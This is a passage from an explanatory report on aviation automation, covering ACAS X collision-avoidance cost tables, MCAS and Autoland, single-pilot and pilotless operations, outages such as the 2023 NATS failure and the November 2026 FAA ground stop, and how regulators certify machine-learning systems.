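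Another Airbus function prevents some advisories. TCAS projects flight paths in straight lines, so it can predict a collision even when a climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another. About 65% of the advisories in the radar study were instructions to level off, which typically arise in this way. The function slows the climb if a traffic advisory appears as the aircraft nears its selected height, so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision.

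### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS contains so many interacting rules that a small change can have effects its designers don't expect. It also issues too many unnecessary advisories in today's denser traffic. The FAA therefore supported a replacement, ACAS X, which chooses advisories from a table of penalty scores.

Designers first describe each encounter by its state, which for vertical advisories consists of the two aircraft's relative altitude and vertical rates, the last advisory, and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. The system can issue one of 16 advisories or none, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

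Each outcome has a penalty, which is large for a collision and much smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The state has to include the last advisory because the program can't identify a reversal without it.

The expected cost *J* of taking action *a* in state *s* is

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) min *J*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the encounter moves to state *s′* one step later. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is the cost of the best action *a′* in each. The probabilities allow for the other aircraft changing its vertical rate and for pilots reacting sooner or later than average.

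The formula defines the cost at each step in terms of the costs one step later, so a computer starts at the end, when the aircraft either have or haven't collided, and works backwards. This method is called dynamic programming. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that engineers do this calculation in advance and load the resulting table onto the aircraft.

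Suppose an advisory carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours. There is a 90% chance that it will level off safely, and in ten seconds you will know whether it will. If it keeps climbing, the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 with an advisory now, 2 in 1,000 with an advisory in ten seconds, and 1 in 5 with no advisory.

Working backwards, the computer first considers the later moment. If the other aircraft is still climbing, an advisory costs 1 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 3, while doing nothing costs 200. The best action is an advisory, at a cost of 3. Now it can compare the choices at the earlier moment:

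- An advisory now costs 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.1.
- Waiting costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because nine times out of ten no advisory is needed.

The table would therefore favour waiting. In 10,000 such encounters, waiting would cut advisories from 10,000 to 1,000 but increase collisions from one to two. If the designers set the penalty for a collision above 9,000, the table would favour an immediate advisory.

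In the example, waiting avoids unnecessary advisories but leads to one extra collision, assuming that pilots always comply. Suppose instead that nine false alarms for every real one led pilots to ignore just 1% more of the advisories. In 1,000 dangerous encounters, they would ignore ten more advisories, and two of those ten encounters would end in collisions. Early advisories would then lead to three collisions, and waiting would lead to two. The designers therefore need to know how pilots react to false alarms before they can set the costs well.

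In flight, sensors don't give the exact state, so ACAS X considers several possible states and selects the action with the lowest average penalty, weighting each state by its probability. Sometimes it issues no advisory even though a collision is seconds away, because neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it.

The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, describe tests with 279 scripted encounters and nine months of ordinary flying. ACAS X coordinates the same way TCAS does because TCAS will remain in use for years. The table ACAS X uses to choose its advice was calculated rather than learned from examples. Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, which are harder to certify.

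### Why advisories stop near the ground

TCAS II issues no resolution advisories within 900 feet of the ground when an aircraft is descending, or within 1,100 feet when it is climbing. FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts* explains that an evasive manoeuvre is riskier close to the ground. Aircraft near airports also fly close together on purpose, so TCAS would otherwise issue many unnecessary advisories.

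On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The jet was too low to receive a resolution advisory.

TCAS had therefore worked as its designers intended. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* blames wider failings, including the Army's failure to notice that its helicopters routinely flew above the permitted heights. Investigators also simulated the accident with newer equipment, and Wagner (2026) presented the results in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The airliner version of ACAS X would have given its traffic advisory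 eight seconds earlier. When they also lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Leaving the jet's TCAS unchanged but giving the helicopter a version of ACAS X still in development cut the risk by more than half.

These results are strong evidence about this accident, but they don't show how many unnecessary advisories a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches. An airliner descending at 700 feet per minute takes about 51 seconds to go from 900 to 300 feet, and a false climb advisory during that time would make the crew abandon the landing. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and, if they prove safe, require airlines to retrofit them.

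Congress has acted more slowly on the limits than on another of the NTSB's concerns. The NTSB objected that a bill would require the FAA to study whether lower limits were feasible but would only have a committee consider the results. Walsh (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, that House and Senate lawmakers had agreed on requirements for equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The jet had been transmitting its own position but couldn't receive those of other aircraft. Lawmakers were still negotiating the rules for military aircraft.

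### Taking the controls from the crew

With most versions of TCAS, pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. Other systems take control without the crew's approval. They differ in when they do so and how easily the crew can regain control.

| System | When it acts | How the crew can stop it | When it stops by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX (original version) | When one sensor shows the nose too high | Trim the other way for a short respite, or cut power to the trim motor | After each push, but it can start again |
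| Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters | Just before a crash becomes unavoidable | Override it from the control stick | When the aircraft is clear of the ground |
| Garmin Autoland | When someone presses a button, or the pilot appears unable to fly | Disconnect it | After landing |

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's engines, which are larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the original version of MCAS used only one at a time.

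On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain corrected it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic trim movements on the 737, did not stop MCAS.

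An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157. Its crew knew of MCAS and cut power to the trim motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Both captains had full formal authority over their aircraft, but they couldn't stop MCAS long enough to recover.

Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. Suppose each sensor fails independently on one flight in 100,000. With one sensor, MCAS could act wrongly on one flight in 100,000. With two, both would have to fail in the same way, which would happen on fewer than one flight in ten billion. MCAS now also acts only once for each event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

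Automatic ground collision avoidance has a much better record. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16 fighters in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain and continually calculates whether the aircraft could still pull up in time. At almost the last moment, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive.

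The system rarely interferes with a pilot who is in control, because it acts so late that such a pilot would almost always have pulled up already. Waiting that long would be hard in an airliner. A fighter can pull about five times the force of gravity to escape, while engineers design airliners for routine limits of about half that. An airliner would have to begin a gentler climb much earlier, when the crew might still be planning to turn away.

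Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system that takes over the rest of the flight. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can activate by itself. It chooses an airport based on factors such as the weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plans by radio, lands and stops the engines. Controllers can't give it a different clearance, so they have to move other aircraft out of the way.

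Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The system activated automatically. The pilots were conscious but chose to leave it on and monitor it because flying conditions were complex, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control (ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025)). The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

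The landing showed that Autoland can work outside tests, even in an aircraft built in 1984 and fitted with the system ten months earlier (King Air Magazine). It was weaker evidence that Autoland can reliably recognise when pilots need it, since these two pilots could still have flown. They could let Autoland complete the flight or do everything themselves, but they couldn't have it keep flying the aircraft while they chose another airport.

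### One pilot in an airliner's cockpit

An airliner normally has at least two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry more so that they can take turns to rest. EASA's research covered two ways to use fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA cites technological progress and the industry's needs as reasons for studying them.

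The research, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, ended in June 2025 with *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which assessed extended minimum-crew and single-pilot operations. It concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). Before it reconsiders, the agency wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*).

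Supporters argue that reduced crews could make flying safer because pilots would get more opportunities to rest. But initial research found more fatigue in the pilot left alone, according to a working paper submitted to the ICAO assembly. Both effects are possible, since the resting pilot may be fresher for the landing while the one flying alone at night has nobody to talk to or to notice a mistake. If something goes wrong, the pilot flying must also wait for help from a colleague who has just woken up. Airlines would save money if two pilots could do a flight that now needs three, but it is unclear whether the extra rest would make up for the risks of leaving one pilot alone during the cruise.

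Pilots' unions see the findings as a clear rejection. The European Cockpit Association said the key finding "could not be clearer" (FLYER), and the US Air Line Pilots Association has also opposed the change. Both represent people whose jobs are at stake, but EASA's research supports their main safety argument. Airbus is expected to continue its own research, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). The findings concern current cockpits and don't rule out making the change with better ones.

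A jet with only one pilot would need a very reliable automatic landing system in case that pilot became unable to fly. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year. If every jet had one pilot, and pilots became unable to fly once in every million hours, this would happen on about 75 flights a year. An automatic landing system that succeeded 99% of the time would still leave an average of one crash every 16 months. With a second pilot on board, even one who is asleep, most of those flights would not depend on the automation.

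### Aircraft without a pilot on board

Cargo flights are the obvious place to start removing pilots altogether, because a crash can hurt people on the ground but nobody on board. In November 2023 the US company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft, with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised from about 50 miles away. The FAA had already accepted the company's plan for certifying its system, which sets out what the company must prove but does not permit commercial flights. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FAA had finished the certification. In 2024 the Chinese company Sichuan Tengden test-flew a twin-engine cargo drone that can carry two tonnes.

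EHang, a Chinese company, is further ahead in carrying passengers. Its EH216-S is a two-seat electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. It flies a preset route without a pilot, and passengers have no flight controls. Staff on the ground monitor the flight and can intervene.

China has approved the aircraft's design and production, and in 2025 it also gave an operating certificate to Hey Airlines, EHang's joint venture in the city of Hefei (闫 (2026), *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). The aircraft had made more than 5,000 flights there by September 2026. The venture was then starting a commercial trial with sightseeing flights and planned to add city commuting and rescue work later (陈 (2026), *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe tritt in Hefei in eine*). Sightseeing flights are much easier than a commuter service because they can wait for good weather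 and return to their starting point.

EHang is expanding quickly. It delivered 36 aircraft in one quarter of 2026, though its losses grew, according to *EHang steigert Auslieferungen deutlich*. *China's EHang Is 'Fast Tracking' Autonomous Air Taxis Globally* (Daleo, 2026) describes a programme that aims to take the aircraft from trials to commercial service in other countries within four months.

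Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) puts the total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. Even if none had ended in a fatal accident, this would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal accident rate was below about one in 33,000 flights. Airliners have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights. The total also doesn't show how many flights carried passengers or took place in poor weather, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a busy city service.

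Pilotless aircraft would also need a way to avoid other traffic. An advisory helps them only if a remote pilot responds in time or the aircraft follows it automatically. Katz and colleagues describe versions of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft that can issue turns as well as climbs and descents, because some of these aircraft climb too slowly to escape vertically. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents, because two aircraft flying head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. After the danger has passed, an uncrewed aircraft may also have to return to its route on its own without causing another conflict.

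## Falling back on people when the system stops

When a machine in aviation stops working, people have to do its work. This happens more often than the reverse, in which Autoland takes over from a pilot who can no longer fly. The procedure and staff that replace the machine are called the fallback. During an outage, the staff usually have full formal authority, but that helps little if work arrives faster than they can do it.

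### What a fallback needs

Someone first has to notice the failure, which is easy when a screen goes blank and much harder when software keeps producing plausible but wrong results. Staff then need some time before the effects reach them. They must also have practised the work recently, because people lose skills they don't use. Finally, they need data they can use without the failed system, such as a passenger list that check-in staff can still read when the computer crashes.

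Finally, traffic has to fall to a level that people can handle. In the example of partly automated control, the controller could safely manage 15 aircraft but was left with 22. If each flight takes 20 minutes to cross the sector and the flights are evenly spread, about 1.1 leave every minute. Even if neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic the moment the automation fails, the controller has too many aircraft for more than six minutes. If nobody notices the failure for two minutes, the overload lasts more than eight. Either the clearances already issued must keep the aircraft apart for that long, or the sector should never accept more than 15.

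### How a backlog grows and clears

On the ground, the extra work becomes a queue. Suppose a service receives 60 flights an hour, and its computer fails for three hours. Staff can handle only 20 an hour by hand, so the queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 120 by the time the computer comes back. The restored service can handle 75 an hour, but 60 new flights still arrive each hour, so the queue shrinks by only 15 an hour and takes another eight hours to clear.

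In general, if demand is *D* flights an hour, the manual rate is *M*, the restored rate is *R* and the outage lasts *H* hours, the recovery takes

*H*(*D* − *M*) / (*R* − *D*)

In the example, the three-hour failure delays 660 flights by an average of one hour. If staff take flights in order, the longest wait is two hours, for flights due one hour after the failure. Small changes in the conditions make a large difference:

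| Change to the example | Flights waiting at restoration | Further hours to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 8 |
| Computer restored after two hours | 80 | 5⅓ |
| Staff handle 40 an hour by hand | 60 | 4 |
| Airlines cancel 60 of the waiting flights | 60 | 4 |
| Restored service handles only 65 an hour | 120 | 24 |

Finding the fault an hour sooner ends the disruption 3 hours and 40 minutes sooner. The last row shows the risk planners take if they fill every slot, because a service with little spare capacity on a normal day recovers very slowly from a disruption. Real recoveries can take even longer, since cancellations leave crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

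### One flight plan in Britain

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the UK air traffic provider NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. The plan included two waypoints with the code DVL, one at Deauville in northern France and the other about 4,000 nautical miles away at Devils Lake in North Dakota. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, it matched the code to Devils Lake, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

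The software couldn't interpret that route, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup then received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. Both had stopped within 20 seconds, according to NATS's report. The software had previously processed more than 15 million flight plans without this problem.

Controllers still had radar and radio, and the system held about four hours of flight data, which should have given engineers time to fix the fault. But the engineer on call was working remotely, couldn't restart the system from there and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS didn't ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure, and automatic processing returned about two hours after that. If NATS had asked at the start and the repair had still taken two hours, the system might have been running again before the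 stored data ran out.

Meanwhile, staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with several hundred normally. NATS kept the airspace safe by restricting traffic, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

NATS and the manufacturer changed the software, added a filter for similar plans and wrote instructions for a faster restart. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority made 34 recommendations in November 2024, including that NATS improve its contingency arrangements and engineering support, and that the whole industry rehearse major incidents together. The rehearsals may matter more than the software change, because the fault it fixed is unlikely to recur in the same form.

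### Checking in by hand at European airports

On the night of 19 September 2025, attackers hit MUSE, software from Collins Aerospace that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports affected. The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed that this was a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment.

Collins said that the problem was limited to electronic check-in and bag drop, and that manual check-in could mitigate it. This was true, but Collins did not mention how slow manual check-in is. If check-in takes one minute per passenger with the software and three minutes by hand, four desks can check in a flight of 180 people in 45 minutes with the software and in 2 hours and 15 minutes by hand. To keep to the timetable, the airline would need 12 desks, with trained staff at each.

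Collins had not yet delivered a secure version of the software, and Brussels Airport didn't have enough spare capacity to handle all 276 departures planned for 22 September without it. The airport asked airlines to cancel about half of them. Airlines with a backup system did better. British Airways, for example, used one to keep operating at Heathrow.

An attack also makes a quick restart risky, because the attackers may still have access to the restored machines. Fallbacks designed for a few hours may therefore have to last for days. When many airports depend on one supplier, its engineers have to help all of them at once. There appears to be no full public account of how the attackers got in, so other airports can't easily check whether they have the same weakness.

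### The US ground stop of November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States. Radar feeds and radio links had become unstable at 17 of its 22 en route centres. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 3,500 aircraft were in the air and all landed safely. Some radar and radio kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots.

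The controllers had much less time than their British colleagues. A flight plan filed in the morning is still useful in the afternoon, but a radar position is nearly useless after ten minutes because an airliner can move 80 nautical miles in that time. Hurt (2026), in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*, quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, who compared the experience to seeing warning lights flash across a car's dashboard on the highway. Controllers had to work out what was wrong while landing aircraft with unreliable equipment.

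In a BBC interview cited by Gruenberg (2026) in *NATCA president outlines cause of disastrous airline ground stop*, Daniels said "There's no playbook for this," but he described a sensible response, which was to spread aircraft out, keep others on the ground and find alternatives. Stopping departures worked because it could be done without knowing what had gone wrong, and every landing left controllers with less to do. The FAA and its contractor lacked a quick way to find the fault.

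The fault was in the telecommunications network that L3Harris runs for the FAA. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds were flooding it. Investigators traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

FAA head Bryan Bedford gave the fullest explanation to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician had failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November the main fibre-optic line had a fault the technician didn't know about, and the router didn't configure properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade of signals on a backup copper line.

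Others emphasized different causes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data" (ABC News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026). L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. According to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the device L3Harris installed, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured. It added that the software change L3Harris had requested was for another manufacturer's router.

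These accounts can be reconciled, because a faulty line, a forced installation, a bad setting and a second router that couldn't handle the problem may all have contributed. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, and L3Harris says it will cooperate (ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)).

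There is no public evidence that AI was responsible. People suspected it because the FAA had extended its planning tool SMART nationwide only three days earlier. Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that officials and the tool's developer denied any link. They would have had reason to deny a link even if there were one, but the technical evidence supports them. The FAA says SMART doesn't feed data into the air traffic control system, and blocking two sites on the telecommunications network ended the flood. The FAA has also found no sign of a cyberattack.

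The agency's claim that its old network, not its modernisation, was to blame is less convincing, because the trouble started while a contractor was installing a new router as part of the modernisation. The old equipment may well have been fragile, though.

PASS (2026), the union that represents FAA technicians, says the contractor was updating its routers in the middle of the day without involving the union's members. In the past, it says, FAA employees assessed the risk of such work and coordinated it. PASS has an interest in this argument because it wants the FAA to hire more technicians, but the argument is good. Friday afternoon was a poor time for an installation that had already failed once. The same mistake would have affected far fewer flights at three in the morning.

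Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the ground stop didn't cause all of them. The delays and cancellations lasted three days and disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026).

The FAA has since disabled the broadcast function on the routers where the flood started and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. L3Harris has promised better monitoring, and Bedford has promised closer supervision of the company. Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again". He may be right, but his promise covers only this incident. In 2009 a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead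 of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). In January 2023 the FAA stopped departures nationwide after contract workers accidentally deleted files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots.

### Choosing a design

A system should stop when its data can no longer be trusted and the people who rely on it can wait. The British software correctly withheld a route it couldn't process, but it could have set that flight plan aside for a person to examine and kept processing the others instead of rejecting them all. Designers should save a complete stop for cases where the fault may have corrupted everything else.

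Continuing with reduced functions keeps more traffic moving, provided staff know exactly which functions they have lost. An intermittent radio can be more dangerous than a dead one if a controller wrongly believes a pilot has heard an instruction.

A second system doesn't help when both fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two systems is down for one hour in every 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are down for one hour in a million. But if a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a cause that stops both, such as a flight plan that neither can process, both are down for about one hour in 10,000, 100 times as often. A backup that runs different software, written by another team, would reduce this risk but cost more to build and maintain.

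Operators also have to test the backup. When a data service failed in September 2025 and halted flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours, the FAA said L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked (CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*). Even a successful switch can disrupt flights. In July 2025 NATS moved to a backup within about 20 minutes of a radar problem, but had to restrict traffic during the switch, and airlines cancelled more than 150 flights.

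Manual work is the most independent backup because people working on paper don't share the computer's faults, but staff forget how to do it. If 15% of staff leave each year and a serious outage happens every five years, more than half the staff on duty at the next outage will never have been through one. Regular practice solves this only if it includes a realistic amount of work. An airport could check in one full flight by hand on a quiet morning and time it. If four desks can handle 80 passengers an hour, managers know how many flights they can keep when the software fails, and can cancel the rest before the passengers leave home.

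## Proving a system safe and assigning responsibility

A fallback limits the harm when a machine fails. Before equipment flies on an airliner, its manufacturer must also show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Engineers have well-tried ways to show this for valves, electronics and conventional software, but these methods work poorly for software that learned its behaviour from data.

### Hazard classes and traceable code

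Engineers first classify each possible failure by its effect, because a failure that could destroy the aircraft has to be much rarer than one that adds to the crew's work. These are the usual targets for large aeroplanes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
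| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur at most once per billion flight hours.

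The severity class assigned to a failure can depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it.

Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when it receives an input that its developers handled wrongly. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how often that will happen. Regulators therefore ask for more rigorous development when a software failure would be more dangerous, rather than asking for a failure rate.

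Suppose a program must raise an alarm when two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. Its developers write this as a requirement, link it to the lines of code that carry it out, and explain or remove any line that serves no requirement. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here. The alarm should sound at 4 miles and 500 feet, but not at 6 miles and 500 feet or at 4 miles and 1,500 feet.

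### How much test flying can prove

A developer might hope to replace this work with a long record of safe operation. If failures occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

exp(−*λT*)

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *λ* per hour, the developer needs about 3/*λ* hours without a failure, because a system that failed at rate *λ* would have only a 5% chance of running that long without one. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly them, and all the world's jets together would need about 40. If one failure occurred during those hours, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion. A significant change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

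Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in 1993 and showed why running two different programs side by side doesn't solve it. The two might fail on the same inputs, and proving that they don't would take about as much testing as proving one program safe. Simulators can produce test hours faster, but only in situations their designers included. Bluebird's copy of London airspace, for example, doesn't yet include radio failures.

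Testing is much more useful for less serious failures. For a major failure, the developer needs 300,000 flight hours, which 100 aircraft can fly in a year, while 3,000 are enough for a minor one.

### Why learned software doesn't fit

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* where the usual methods fail for neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from training data, so much of that behaviour was never written down as a requirement. The network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, often millions of them, and an engineer can't identify which weights carry out a particular requirement.

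Coverage tests also lose their value with neural networks. If the tests for the alarm program miss a condition, some code goes untested and the developers can see the gap. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

Regulators accept that established methods of proving a system safe do not suffice for machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Britain's Civil Aviation Authority drafted a special condition for learned systems, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes were inadequate. Replacement methods are still immature. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine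 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, found that developers are still unsure how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The evidence EASA wants instead

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose, so that pilots can check their approach. EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper*, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describes the evidence the company would need.

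The company must first define the conditions in which the network will work, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. This limits what the company has to prove. It also means that good test results are not evidence of how the network will perform on a snow-covered runway, unless the company included snow in both the definition and the tests.

The training and test data must then represent those conditions. If four factors matter, such as weather and the angle of the sun, and the company divides each into five ranges, there are 625 combinations. A set of 100,000 pictures spread evenly would include 160 of each combination. With eight factors there are 390,625 combinations, so the same set would leave most of them without a picture, and the company would have to justify which gaps it considers harmless.

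Learning assurance is the documented work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. The company sets performance targets, tests the network on pictures that weren't used in training, and checks that small changes such as glare don't distort the result. It must also estimate how well the network will perform on pictures the network has never received, and confirm that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's smaller computer.

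That estimate is hard to turn into a safety target. If the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test pictures, the company can be 95% confident that the network is wrong on fewer than three in 10,000. At one picture a second, that rate still allows about one wrong picture an hour. Comparing successive pictures would remove many isolated errors, but it would help less if the same glare spoiled ten pictures in a row.

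EASA distinguishes explanations for pilots from those for engineers and investigators. On approach, a pilot may need only an outline around the detected runway and a warning when the picture is poor. An investigator needs the recorded pictures, the exact version of the network that processed them and its output. The company must also design the human role, including training, alerts and, at Level 2, the ability to override the system's actions at any time.

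Some risk may remain even after all this, so EASA allows for extra protection around the network. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance once in 100 hours, and a conventional check against the aircraft's satellite position misses one in 1,000 of those errors. Dangerous guidance would then reach the pilots once in 100,000 hours, which is the target for a major failure. As with backup computers, this calculation holds only if the network and the check don't fail for the same reason.

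After approval, the company has to keep measuring the system's performance and checking for deterioration. In *Navigating the Runway*, the training publisher Halldale reports that EASA told it certified systems may not learn while in operation. Developers may retrain them on the ground and release the new version as a controlled change. If a network changed on every flight, its past record would be poor evidence about the current version.

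The evidence EASA requires depends on both the AI level and the hazard. For now, it will accept aircraft components trained on labelled examples only at software levels C and D, and components trained without labels only at D. A developer can't claim a lower level for part of a learned component. EASA's stated reasons are limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for the most critical uses. The limit is also close to the point where testing becomes impractical. Showing by testing that hazardous failures are rare enough would take 30 million failure-free hours, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need ten years to fly.

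The weakest part of the scheme may be the link between its steps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into evidence about a particular network. EASA warns that some of its objectives may be beyond current technology.

### Europe's unfinished rules

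The *Concept Paper* is guidance, so EASA has been turning it into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses.

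A second proposal will add these general standards to the regulations for each branch of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned the proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's article. Without it, the standards are not directly connected to the rules under which companies apply for approval.

The draft third issue of the *Concept Paper*, which covers Level 3, is further from becoming law. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026. The draft also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or stored knowledge. It would give EASA guidance for some software that its 2024 levels leave out, such as an expert system that uses written rules to advise pilots.

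In the meantime, EASA handles applications through special conditions it writes for each project. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected systems that warn of a runway overrun to be approved first, followed by systems that detect other traffic. However, EASA listed no approved system when it summarised its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026.

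More autonomous systems will take much longer to approve. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

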